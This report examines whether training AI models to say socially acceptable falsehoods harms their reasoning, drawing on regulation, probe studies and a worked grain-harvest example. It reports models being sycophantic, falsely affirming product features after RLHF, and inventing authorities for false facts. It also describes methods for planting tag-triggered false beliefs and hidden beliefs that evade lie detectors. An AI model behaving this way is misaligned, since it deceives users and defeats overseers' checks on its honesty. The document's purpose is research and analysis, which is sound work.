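# Whether Training AI Models to Say Acceptable but Untrue Things Makes Their Reasoning Worse

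## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build AI chatbots train them to give true answers and also to avoid giving offence, and sometimes a single answer cannot do both. In a minor case from December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user asked it whether men are taller than women on average. ChatGPT hedged, even though men are taller by more than ten centimetres in most countries and hardly anyone objects to hearing so. It probably hedged because the question resembles others about the sexes for which its training had penalised blunt replies.

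The hedge itself did little harm. The larger worry is how such training affects the rest of a model's work. Suppose a developer rewards a model for saying things that are politically or socially acceptable but false. The model may learn only what to say on those topics, much as a press officer does. Or it may also reason worse about other matters. Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer, has even claimed that forcing an AI to say false things drives it insane. The question is the same whichever political side favors the falsehood.

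### How a model learns what to say

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly picking a likely next piece, usually a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next piece of an enormous body of writing and adjusts the weights after every error. The model learns a lot about the world this way. For example, it learns that men are taller than women on average, because clothing sizes, sports records and medical tables all reflect the difference.

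Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, on a smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. Typically, raters compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score answers by how much raters would like them. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

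In that procedure, the truth of an answer matters only as far as the raters recognise and reward it. If they score a pleasant false answer above an unwelcome true one, the training makes the false answer more likely, by the same mechanism that teaches the model to be polite. A palatable falsehood is a false factual statement that a model is rewarded for making because it is politically or socially acceptable.

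Training a model to say untrue things about one topic could conceivably harm its reasoning about others, because the model uses the same weights for every topic. Developers also rely on the effects of training to spread. They expect a few thousand corrected answers to teach a model to avoid insults that appeared in none of the examples, but nobody can predict exactly how far the effects will reach.

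Many current models also write a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. People read it to find out how the model reached its answer. This works only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning it states the considerations that produced the answer.

### False answers and other unsatisfactory ones

Complaints about dishonest chatbots group together answers that are quite different. For example, Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election. That is settled, but a convenient falsehood about it would please the American right. There are several ways a model could avoid saying that Biden won.

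| Kind of answer | Example | What the model asserts |
|---|---|---|
| False assertion | "Donald Trump won." | A false fact |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss elections." | Nothing about the election |
| Hedge | "It's hard to say who won." | That the matter is open, which is false here |
| Selective omission | An account of the lawsuits over the count that leaves out how they ended | True facts that mislead when put together |
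| Value judgement | "Trump deserved to win." | An opinion |
| Attributed claim | "Trump says that he won." | A true fact about what someone says |

The false assertion is the clear case of a palatable falsehood. A hedge is also one when the evidence strongly favors one side, because the model then misdescribes the evidence, but the same words would be honest if the question were open. A refusal may not help the person asking, but it trains the model to stay silent rather than to say something false. Attributed claims are relevant to a developer under political pressure because a model can learn to report the official line without learning to assert it. For example, "The government says that the protest was a riot" remains true whatever happened at the protest.

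The word "untrue" is easy to apply to claims about height or a certified election result, but harder to apply to many of the topics people want chatbots to be careful about. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment depends on the size of the increase, the local labour market and the period studied, and economists interpret the evidence differently. A rater who marks either a plain yes or a plain no as false is partly enforcing one side's view. Some disputes are about definitions, and people could agree on all the facts without settling them. An experimenter who wants a clean result therefore does best to use claims that everyone agrees are false, though this makes the experiment somewhat less realistic.

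Training models for truth does not make them politically neutral either. Suyash Fulay, Jad Kabbara and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained reward models on true and false statements with little or no political content, such as that the British Museum is in London (true) and that the Danube is the longest river in Africa (false). MIT News reported in *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias* (2024) that these models still scored left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones, and that the gap appeared to grow with model size. The gap was widest on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, and it shrank or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

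The political statements that MIT News gives as examples are policy opinions, such as that the law should mandate paid family leave, so the experiment does not show a model favoring falsehoods. It does show that training a model for accuracy may give it a political slant, and that a developer who then trains away the slant has to check whether the model has become less accurate.

### Where the pressure comes from

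Some of the pressure to say acceptable but untrue things comes from raters, who may prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them. Researchers call the resulting habit in models sycophancy. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses a related incentive mathematically. It assumes an AI that knows more than the user and gives weight both to accuracy and to how well off the user feels. Such an AI tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect the tilt can correct for the predictable part, but they still learn less because the advice varies less with the facts. Users who don't expect it take the tilted advice as accurate. The distortion matters most for people whose political preferences and prior beliefs diverge, such as someone who wants a policy to work but suspects that it doesn't. The analysis is theoretical,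 so it doesn't establish how strong the incentive is in any real chatbot.

Company policy adds to this. Reporters often try to coax offensive remarks out of new chatbots, so a company that wants to avoid bad press tells its raters to penalize such remarks. Raters then have to reward answers for being helpful, true and inoffensive. The model may learn to make things up confidently if raters penalize unhelpful answers, and to hedge about height if they penalize offensive ones carelessly.

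China's central government puts the requirement in writing in its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public on the mainland. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Communist Party's official list of civic virtues, and prohibits content that, among other things, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also requires effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable. Article 14, which bears most directly on training, requires a provider who discovers illegal content to stop generating it and to correct the model through measures that include "model optimization training".

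*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has been in effect since 1 November 2025. It requires that at least 90 percent of sampled model output be free of 31 listed types of risk, and suggests fine-tuning on safety examples as one way to achieve this. A provider must refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to elicit illegal content, and must answer everything else, which limits how much a developer can rely on refusals. The clause on accuracy calls for output that conforms better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". These usually agree, but the clause does not rank them for cases where they conflict, so a developer who trains a model towards mainstream perception may be teaching it a falsehood in the name of accuracy. It is uncertain how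 strictly the authorities enforce the standard. Its American translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the more stringent measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

The American case is odder because its rule requires truth. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025). Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its developer also must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

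The order gives three examples of what it is meant to stop. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, a false depiction that fits the idea of a palatable falsehood well. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races, which is an unequal refusal. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which is a value judgement. A developer could therefore remove every false statement from its model's output and still break the neutrality principle.

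The order's account of DEI raises a further difficulty because it covers both the distortion of facts about race or sex and the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Evidence can partly settle whether a given employer's decisions show unconscious bias, but an official might still consider a model ideological for reporting that evidence accurately. Supporters can fairly reply that the order targets the kind of training that produced the Viking images. The text supports both readings, so much depends on who applies it.

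The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires vendors to supply basic documents about the model and a way to submit complaints about its output. For some uses, agencies may also ask about training that affects factual accuracy, content filters, and changes made to satisfy foreign governments. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too, and it expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, considers the memo relatively limited because it bans no particular model and mainly requires disclosure.

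Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, brought its own contract clause into force on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to come. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final wording drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements and requires only "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that such content could mean very different things to different people.

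The Pentagon kept both principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that its memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance mandatory and supplies template contract language. Contractors get 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparently noncompliant output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. A single disputed answer can therefore affect a contractor's business, and the easiest response to repeated complaints may be to train the model not to give that answer, whether or not it was true. The pressure comes from the buyer's power to call an answer ideological, which passes to whoever wins the next election. Neither the order nor the budget office's memo prescribes a false answer.

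### What "worse reasoning" can mean

People who say that such training damages reasoning may have quite different kinds of damage in mind.

The simplest form of worse reasoning is lower accuracy on unrelated problems. For example, a model trained to deny the height difference might then score lower in algebra or programming. Because any fine-tuning can change scores, the model should be compared with a matched control, a second model trained on the same kind and amount of data but with true answers.

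The damage may also be limited to conclusions that depend on the false claim. Suppose that men average 175 cm and women 162 cm, that heights in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm, and that the groups are the same size. Then about 24 percent of men and 0.5 percent of women are taller than 180 cm, so women make up roughly 2 percent of the people above that height. A model that assumed equal averages and equal spreads would put the figure at 50 percent. It could do the arithmetic correctly and pass a mathematics test, but a company that used its answer to plan a clothing range would lose money by making too many clothes for tall women.

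Finally, the model may work out which answer will be welcome and then build a case for it, instead of reasoning toward the true answer. It could still do well in algebra, where people have no preferred answer, and it would be right about politics whenever the welcome answer was true. Its errors would show only when the welcome answer was false, which makes this damage easy to miss in ordinary testing. The chain of thought is the natural place to look for it, provided that the chain of thought is faithful. The new GSA clause requires a summary of the steps that a system records while it works, but MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that the clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

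## How a model can hold one answer and give another

A model that denies the height difference between men and women may still use it when estimating clothing sizes. If so, it has learned to deny the fact without losing it. This may be worse than losing the fact, since *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that models trained to assert a false fact misbehaved more on other questions the more strongly they retained the true one. Researchers can't tell from a model's reply to a direct question whether it has lost a fact or only learned to deny it, so they need other ways to find out what it treats as true.

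In this report, "model belief" means what a model treats as true across several different tests. The term is shorthand and implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life. A model is in "belief conflict" when it asserts a claim that the other tests show it still treats as false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) calls such an assertion a knowing falsehood, and notes that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something.

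### Measuring model belief

The easiest measure to run is a multiple-choice question. The experimenter asks whether men are taller than women on average, with A for yes and B for no, and records the probability the model gives each letter. A model that puts 90 percent on A appears to treat the claim as true. But these probabilities are still output, so training that changes what the model says can change them too.

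A truthfulness probe is meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, using the model's internal computation rather than its output. As a model processes a statement, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The experimenter records the activations for many true statements and many false ones, then fits a simple classifier that separates the two groups. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used 800 of each. The fitted probe is a direction in the space of activations, and it gives a new statement a higher truth score the further the statement's activations lie along that direction.

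Fine-tuning can rotate that direction. In one model, Sturgeon and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.58 between the directions before and after fine-tuning, where 1 would mean no change. A probe fitted before fine-tuning may therefore be inaccurate afterwards, so they fitted a new one to each fine-tuned model.

Probes and answers can also disagree for reasons other than belief conflict. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) compared probes with direct questions in older models that had not been trained to lie. On one set of questions, the probes were more than 20 percent more accurate. Most of their advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers to which a probe gave a 70 percent chance were right about 70 percent of the time. A gap between probe and answer is therefore weak evidence of belief conflict unless a matched control lacks the gap.

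Another approach is to check whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five replies from the ordinary assistant, with no incentive to lie, and counts a consistent answer as its default belief. Other experimenters reword the question or push back on the reply. These checks work badly if training has taught the model to repeat the falsehood however anyone asks. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say that questioning a model is often enough to establish a belief, but may fail when the model is keeping up a lie.

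Finally, an experimenter can give the model a task that depends on the claim without mentioning it, such as ordering stock for a clothing shop. This is the most direct measure of reasoning, but it can still mislead, because a model may reason from a premise it treats as false, as people do in logic exercises.

These tools work least well on models trained to hide their beliefs, which is where they matter most. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and confirmed the beliefs from their chains of thought. Detectors based on activations or answer probabilities did far worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A second model that read the chain of thought reached 82 percent balanced accuracy, partly because the confirmation step favored beliefs that appeared in the chain of thought.

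### What the training might change

Suppose a developer trains a model to say that men and women are equally tall. At least four things could happen inside it, and they would look different to an experimenter.

| Effect of the training | Multiple choice and probe | Ordering stock for a clothing shop | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The falsehood replaces the belief | Heights are equal | Same sizes for both sexes | True answers |
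| The model learns a local exception | Heights differ | Larger sizes for men | True answers |
| The model learns to play a dishonest speaker | Heights differ | Depends on whether the task brings out the same speaker | False answers where such a speaker would give them |
| The model becomes indifferent to truth | Heights differ | Whatever seems welcome | Answers that depend little on what the model treats as true |

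Repeating a false claim often enough in training can replace a model's belief. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued pretraining models on text that contained false facts, and probability moved from the correct answers to the incorrect ones, so the models did not just become less certain. That training is more like flooding a model with false documents than like RLHF.

When a model is trained to answer wrongly only in certain cases, it is hard to tell whether it still holds the right answer in those cases. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model might keep the right answer and withhold it from Alice, or training might have taught it that a different answer is right when Alice asks, and its replies would be the same either way.

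Pretraining can teach a model to imitate a dishonest speaker. Reliable and unreliable people both write text, and a model predicts the next word better if it can tell which kind of writer produced it. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) tested this idea on a model trained on equations from made-up agents. A probe could distinguish true answers from false ones on new operations only when the truthful agents had enough in common to form a group. If training on false answers about height pushes a model towards the unreliable group, it may start to give false answers on topics that no rater scored.

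To measure how fully a model adopts a character's beliefs, Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, play historical figures such as Darwin. They tested it on false claims that people believed at the time, such as that an invisible aether carries light. They scored the claims with a probe of the model's internal activations, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the claims' score by only 0.05. The model stood by the claims 14 percent of the time when challenged, and reasoned from them in follow-up questions about 35 percent of the time.

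Emergent misalignment had a deeper effect on the model. This is harmful or dishonest behaviour on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In a misaligned version of the same model, probe scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Across a wider range of statements, the model defended the claim 56 percent of the time and reasoned from it 82 percent of the time. More thorough character training produced similar behaviour (62 and 70 percent) but raised probe scores by only 0.12. Real models may therefore fall between the rows of the table, and an experimenter who relied on one measure could easily put them in the wrong row.

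### Evidence that the true answer survives

Sycophancy is the closest well-studied behavior to saying acceptable but untrue things. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asked whether a sycophantic model fails to notice the user's mistake or notices it and agrees anyway. The study looks at attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Each model studied has between about 200 and 5,000 of them.

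In the models Pandey tested, broadly the same attention heads respond whether the model is flattering a user, lying on instruction or processing a false sentence. To study sycophancy, Pandey ranked each model's heads by how much their output changed depending on whether the user's stated opinion was right or wrong. A second ranking used different questions and prompts that ordered the model to assert a falsehood. Across seven models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The sycophancy ranking matched a ranking based on plain true and false statements even more closely, at 0.80 to 0.97 across twelve models.

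To find out what these heads do, Pandey switched off the ones that ranked highest for both sycophancy and false statements. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, sycophantic agreement rose from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy at judging facts hardly changed, going from 69 to 70 percent. The heads evidently help the model resist a mistaken user, and it can judge facts without them. This is good evidence that the model's sycophancy is not simply ignorance. The same test provides little evidence about another model, Qwen3-8B, because it scored 50 percent on facts before and after, and guessing would produce that score on a balanced true-or-false test.

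Pandey compared two versions of Llama 70B that have the same underlying model but differ in the later stages of training, which Meta had updated. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39 percent to 3.5 percent in the newer version, but the share of top heads common to sycophancy and false statements fell only from 79 to 71 percent. This suggests that training can greatly reduce sycophantic agreement while leaving most of this overlap in place. However, the change here was towards honesty, and training towards a falsehood might not work the same way.

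Agreement on matters of opinion used many of the same attention heads, but their output pointed in a direction almost unrelated to factual correctness. A model that learns to go along with a user's politics is therefore not necessarily learning to override facts, which supports treating value judgements separately from false assertions. Pandey tested only open models in single exchanges. In the largest models, switching the heads off no longer had a clear effect, probably because other heads can do the same job.

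In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be cautious about detecting such cases. They propose that a model has many truth directions, some of which work for nearly every kind of statement and others for only one. To collect sycophantic lies, they asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked again while posing as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They compared cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it kept its original answer.

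Probes trained on other kinds of truth, such as definitions and empirical facts, were poor at detecting these switches. Detection is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random honest answer above a random lie, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored 0.74 on Llama models that had only been pretrained. On the chat versions, which had further training (post-training) to make them assistants, the score fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Post-training had moved the direction for sycophantic lying away from the directions for other kinds of truth. A probe trained on every kind of truth at once still did well, so the information was still there.

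The two findings are compatible, because the same heads can write in different directions. Together, they mean that a developer who checks a chatbot with a probe built from ordinary facts may miss the agreeable falsehoods that the chatbot's training encouraged. Some of the changes of answer may not be lies, though. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics prefers answer A, it can be sensible for the model to move towards A, and its belief may have changed along with its answer.

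### Measuring indifference to truth

A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, whereas the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures this disregard in models. For each statement, it takes the model's belief p to be the probability the model gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question, and compares p with what the model claims.

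Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in statements it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, q is the share of statements it claims are true, and r is the correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose a sales assistant has beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 about four statements. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. A systematic liar would claim the reverse, which makes r −0.99 but leaves the index at 0.01, so only the sign of r distinguishes lying from honesty. If the assistant affirmed only the first and last statements because the customer would like to hear them, r would be 0 and the index would be 1.

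Liang and colleagues tested models, including Llama-3-8b, as shopping assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded user satisfaction. The customer wanted a certain feature, and the assistant had private information that showed the product had the feature, showed the product lacked it, or didn't mention it.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
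|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the models became less committed to reporting the truth but mostly did not become confused about it. The pattern fits indifference better than lying, because the assistant usually said yes whatever its information showed. Users gave more than 80 percent of replies the top rating.

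The index takes multiple-choice probabilities as the model's belief, so it inherits their problems, and it is undefined for a model that says yes to everything. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o scored 0.952 and 0.987, close to total indifference. But every scenario in that test contained bad news about the product, so the models' beliefs may have varied little, which alone pushes a correlation towards zero. The correlations printed beside those scores, −0.48 and −0.13, also do not fit the index's formula. Correlations of −0.048 and −0.013 would, so the decimal points may be misplaced. The before-and-after comparison is sounder, although it concerns sales talk, not politics.

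### A belief that a tag switches on

A model may also hold different answers in different settings. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. When they gave it more theatrical roles, Gemini almost always returned to its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. The researchers suspect that a plausible prompt can change what a model believes, in which case a model that contradicts itself between two conversations is not lying.

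Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, built such a switch deliberately. An existing method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on invented articles and textbook passages that all take one false fact for granted. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a tag containing its fact. They then tested the model with tags containing false facts it had not been trained on. In one test, the tag contained the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and they asked the model roughly how high Canada's capital is above sea level.

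An answer counted as belief only if it followed the false fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in the chain of thought. On simple questions, the original model, Qwen3-8B, met this standard 9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. Part of the increase reflects the scoring rule. In a smaller test, the original model followed the false fact 30 percent of the time, but it followed the fact without citing the prompt only 8 percent of the time. Training therefore partly taught the model to stop naming the source.

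The model's activations make it more plausible that its belief really changed. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates activations into the words they point towards, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while the model answered. These words came up often when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but in the trained model they were about as rare as for true facts. The belief was still shallower than one learned from synthetic documents about a single fact, in that the model gave it up more readily when a user pushed back.

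As far as the tool could detect, the model treated the false claim as true when the tag was present, rather than keeping a true answer and covering it with a false one. Whether this happened only with the tag depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. At the chosen rate, the model followed false facts only when the tag was present, but at two higher rates it also followed them without the tag. A developer who wants a model to repeat an official claim in one product and reason from the truth elsewhere could therefore fail because of a training setting unrelated to the claim. In this case, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall noticeably.

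### What probes may be picking up

Much of this evidence depends on probes, and a probe learns whatever best separates its training examples. True statements differ from false ones in ways other than truth, such as being repeated more often. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that a probe might detect how commonly people hold a belief, and acknowledges that this is difficult to separate from what the model believes. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their own probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

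The objection is serious here because palatable falsehoods are often popular. If a probe scores a flattering national myth as true, the model may treat the myth as true, or the probe may be responding to how many people repeat it. The same problem can arise with true claims. After a model is trained against the height difference, a probe might still score the difference as true because so much text mentions it, even if the model no longer uses it for anything.

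Probe readings sometimes follow things other than truth. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B at the start of a conversation and checked its reading after the user's next message. The reading moved with whichever answer the model kept, as if it tracked commitment to an answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that below-chance accuracy does not by itself show that the model no longer represents the truth, since a probe that is nearly always wrong still separates true from false, with the labels reversed.

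The objection applies only partly to experiments that intervene in the model, such as Pandey's, because they change behavior and do not only read a signal. But interventions also show that a model does not necessarily use a truth direction that can be read from it. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B along directions specific to one kind of truth, it favored correct answers slightly more on average, but it did slightly worse when they steered it along the general truth direction.

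A better test would use claims that are popular but false, such as common misconceptions that the model normally corrects. An experimenter could train one copy to assert the misconceptions and a matched control to deny them, then check which copy relies on them in a calculation. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) has the right kind of control, with matched honest and dishonest versions of five models, but it does not test whether the dishonest versions still distinguish true claims from false ones.

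## The argument that one falsehood spreads to other conclusions

A model that keeps a true fact but asserts a false one still has to answer other questions that depend on the fact. Some people argue that this makes even a single falsehood hard to contain. Their argument has four steps:

1. Facts bear on one another, so a false claim conflicts with many true ones.
2. A model that asserts a false claim must therefore either carry it into related conclusions or keep it as an exception, which it repeats on request but never uses.
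3. If the model carries the claim over, the related conclusions are wrong.
4. If the model keeps an exception, it has to learn where the exception stops, and it will make mistakes near the border.

Training a model to state a falsehood makes its reasoning worse, whether the falsehood spreads to other conclusions or the model keeps it separate from them. How much worse depends on how many other facts the falsehood is related to and how well the model can keep it separate.

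Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argued in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) that facts are connected. He imagines telling a geologist that a pebble came from a particular beach. The geologist might notice that it is the wrong kind of rock or not worn enough, and a liar who knows little geology can't see that risk. One lie also tends to require another. For example, a man who invents secret negotiations with a big client may have to explain why his friend can't ring his boss about them. Yudkowsky grants that many lies never escalate, and he thinks silence carries less of this risk than lying, which is a point in favor of models that refuse to answer.

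Readers replied that many lies go undetected because nobody checks, and that people easily overestimate how tightly facts are connected. The pebble example supports the second reply. When Yudkowsky reused it with a pebble from a driveway, a geologist told him that most driveway pebbles come from beaches anyway. The first reply matters less for AI models than for liars, because a false figure can ruin a model's calculation even if nobody checks it.

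Some falsehoods affect very little. An inflated crowd figure for a president's inauguration would mislead hardly anyone except a few transit planners, but an inflated harvest figure would be much worse.

### A false harvest figure

Suppose a country of 50 million people needs 300 kg of grain per person each year, or 15 million tonnes in total. It harvests 14 million tonnes, but its government announces 20 million, and a developer rewards a model for repeating the official figure.

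| | True figure | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 14 million tonnes | 20 million tonnes |
| Grain per person | 280 kg | 400 kg |
| Compared with need | 1 million tonnes short | 5 million tonnes to spare |

A model that reasoned from the official figure would calculate that the country can export 5 million tonnes. If the government exported that much, 9 million tonnes would remain, or 180 kg per person, which is 40 percent less than people need.

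The model has to choose between spreading the falsehood and keeping an exception when an answer depends on the size of the harvest but the question doesn't ask for it. Most questions don't require this choice. The model can explain how to treat wheat rust or bake bread, for example, without using either figure.

| Question | Answer if the falsehood spreads | Answer if the exception holds |
|---|---|---|
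| How big was the harvest? | 20 million tonnes | 20 million tonnes |
| How much grain can we export? | 5 million tonnes | None, and we need to import 1 million |
| Why is bread so expensive? | Traders must be hoarding grain | Grain is scarce |
| How many 50-tonne wagonloads will the harvest fill? | 400,000 | 280,000 |

The high price of bread is hard to explain if the official figure is true. A model that reasons from that figure has to find another explanation, and may blame traders who have done nothing wrong.

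The wagon question shows why an exception is hard to maintain. It sounds like transport planning, so a model that gives the official figure only in political conversations would answer 280,000. Anyone can multiply that by 50 and get the true harvest. The developer could penalise this answer too, but then the railway would prepare for 120,000 wagonloads that don't exist. Each time the developer penalises another answer that reveals the truth, the falsehood affects more of the model's useful work.

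### Whether a falsehood can damage the rules of reasoning

The errors so far all depend on the harvest. In *Dark Side Epistemology* (2008), Yudkowsky describes how a lie could do wider damage. Someone who denies that humans evolved has to misdescribe the retina, the brain and almost everything else about the body. It is easier to deny the theory of evolution, which connects those facts, and then to misstate what scientists mean by a "theory". The person has now gone from false facts to false general laws, and then to false rules of reasoning. Yudkowsky also imagines someone who believes there is a dragon in his garage and, when a friend asks for evidence, replies that beliefs about dragons don't need any.

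Something similar could happen with the harvest. Suppose a user points out that the country's mills and stores received only 13 million tonnes. The model could reply that the mills' and stores' records are wrong, that deliveries are a poor guide to harvests, or that nobody needs to check official statistics. A model that learned to give the last reply might apply the same rule to drug trials or company accounts, and so reason worse about subjects unrelated to grain.

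One reader of the essay objected that people who deceive others on purpose often know exactly what they are doing. Otherwise, the reader added, a superintelligence would become stupid by lying to its operator. This objection is good, and it fits a model that has learned to deny a fact it still retains. Whether training also harms the model's reasoning probably depends on what raters reward. If they reward only the official figure, the model gets no practice defending it. If they also challenge the figure and reward whichever defence sounds best, they train the model to argue badly.

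Models sometimes invent support for false facts. Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in the tag that their model had learned to rely on, then gave it a programming task and a request for advice that both depended on the fact. The model made up authorities to support the fact and dismissed the true account as outdated. Inventing evidence is less harmful, though, than following a general rule that claims don't need evidence.

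### Musk's claim and HAL 9000

In February 2026, Elon Musk said on *Cheeky Pint*, the podcast of Stripe co-founder John Collison, that making an AI politically correct could make it "go insane and do terrible things". He described making an AI politically correct as programming it to lie, so that it says things it doesn't believe, or giving it incompatible axioms.

Belief conflict and incompatible axioms are different problems. A model in belief conflict says things it doesn't believe, but it could still reason well from what it does believe. A model with incompatible axioms treats two contradictory claims as true, so it reasons from a faulty starting point even when it is trying to be honest.

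Musk's example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on its crew. In his account, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to an alien monolith and to keep them from knowing what it was, so it concluded that it had to deliver them dead. Musk thinks the story's lesson is that people shouldn't make an AI lie.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), was baffled by this reading. He takes HAL to be an AI that does what people asked for rather than what they wanted. Musk's own account fits that interpretation better. HAL's orders caused the trouble, not a false belief, and HAL reasoned soundly, since killing the crew satisfied both orders and it had no order to keep them alive. Musk has a point that the secrecy caused the conflict, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel describes the strain of concealing the truth as part of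 HAL's breakdown. But the story is fiction, so it isn't evidence about how language models respond to training.

Earlier in the interview, Musk gave a reason to doubt that official falsehoods ruin reasoning. Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing him with Collison, worried that an AI could seek the truth in physics and still have bad values, as Soviet and Nazi physicists had discovered new physics. Musk answered that these physicists had to seek the truth for their work to succeed, and that being stuck in a system doesn't mean believing in it. If so, a physicist could repeat the party line and still do good physics, and perhaps a model could too. But this comparison is more favorable to the model than the harvest example, because a country's grain exports depend on its harvest, while a rocket's path doesn't depend on party doctrine.

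### Why a contradiction does not lead to every conclusion

Musk's remark about incompatible axioms resembles a result in classical logic, the standard system that mathematicians use, in which a contradiction implies every statement. If someone accepts that the harvest was 20 million tonnes, they must also accept that either the harvest was 20 million tonnes or the moon is made of cheese, because an "either-or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is true. If they also accept that the harvest was not 20 million tonnes, they must conclude that the moon is made of cheese. The same steps work with any other statement in place of the one about the moon.

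A language model predicts text rather than deriving every consequence of a list of axioms. People often contradict themselves in the writing that models learn from, but they almost never go on to infer unrelated claims from the contradiction. A model could carry out the proof if a user asked for it, but nothing in an ordinary question about grain makes it combine the two claims and follow those steps.

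The harm from a contradiction is more limited. The model's answer depends on which of the two claims the question is about. The model might tell the trade ministry, which asks about the official surplus, that the country can export 5 million tonnes, and tell the health ministry, which asks about hunger, that the country should import 1 million. If both ministries follow the advice, the country ends up with 10 million tonnes, or 200 kg per person. Each answer makes sense alone, so neither ministry has reason to suspect a problem.

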